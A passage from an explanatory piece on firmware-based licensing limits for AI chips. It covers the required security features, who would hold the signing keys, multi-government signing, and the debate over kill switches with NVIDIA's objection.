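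4. The chip runs until it has used up the allowance, which takes about six weeks of continuous work, and then needs a new licence.

Petrie's design relies on three security features: firmware signature verification, rollback protection and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall older firmware that didn't require a licence. Petrie says public documentation suggests that NVIDIA's H100 chip already has all three features, so a firmware update might be enough to implement the design. He acknowledges an attacker with the right equipment could still defeat the limit physically, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive.

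An update can only restrict chips that receive it. The owner of a chip that already works without a licence has a strong reason not to install new firmware, so the maker would have to install the firmware before selling the chip.

Such a limit controls who may use a chip and for how long, but not what they use it for. The firmware can count hours the same way whether the chip is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. The regulator would have to judge the chip's use when deciding whom to license, based on inspections or what the owner told it.

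The chip maker and the regulator would hold the important keys. The chip maker could use its firmware key to remove the limit or add new ones. The regulator could use its licence key to keep any chip running, and a thief who copied that key could supply licences to smugglers. The regulator could also stop chips by declining to sign licences.

Several governments could share the second power. If every licence needed signatures from two out of three regulators, no single government could shut down a foreign company's chips, and a thief would need two keys. But any two governments could still agree to refuse to sign, much as two could have agreed on an entry in Apple's database.

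The main objection to a limit of this kind is that it lets someone switch off other people's computers. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure and would invite attacks. He rejected the comparison with remote wiping on phones because that is an optional feature that the user controls. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but foreign buyers have the same worry. A hospital abroad that used licensed chips to read scans could lose the use of those chips within six weeks of a dispute between its government and the regulator's.

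Supporters can fairly answer that a published licensing scheme is not a secret backdoor, and that buyers would know about it before they paid. They can also point out that NVIDIA already controls its chips' firmware and could sign a version that stops them from working. But the owner of a working chip can decline to install that version, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops working unless the regulator keeps renewing the licence.
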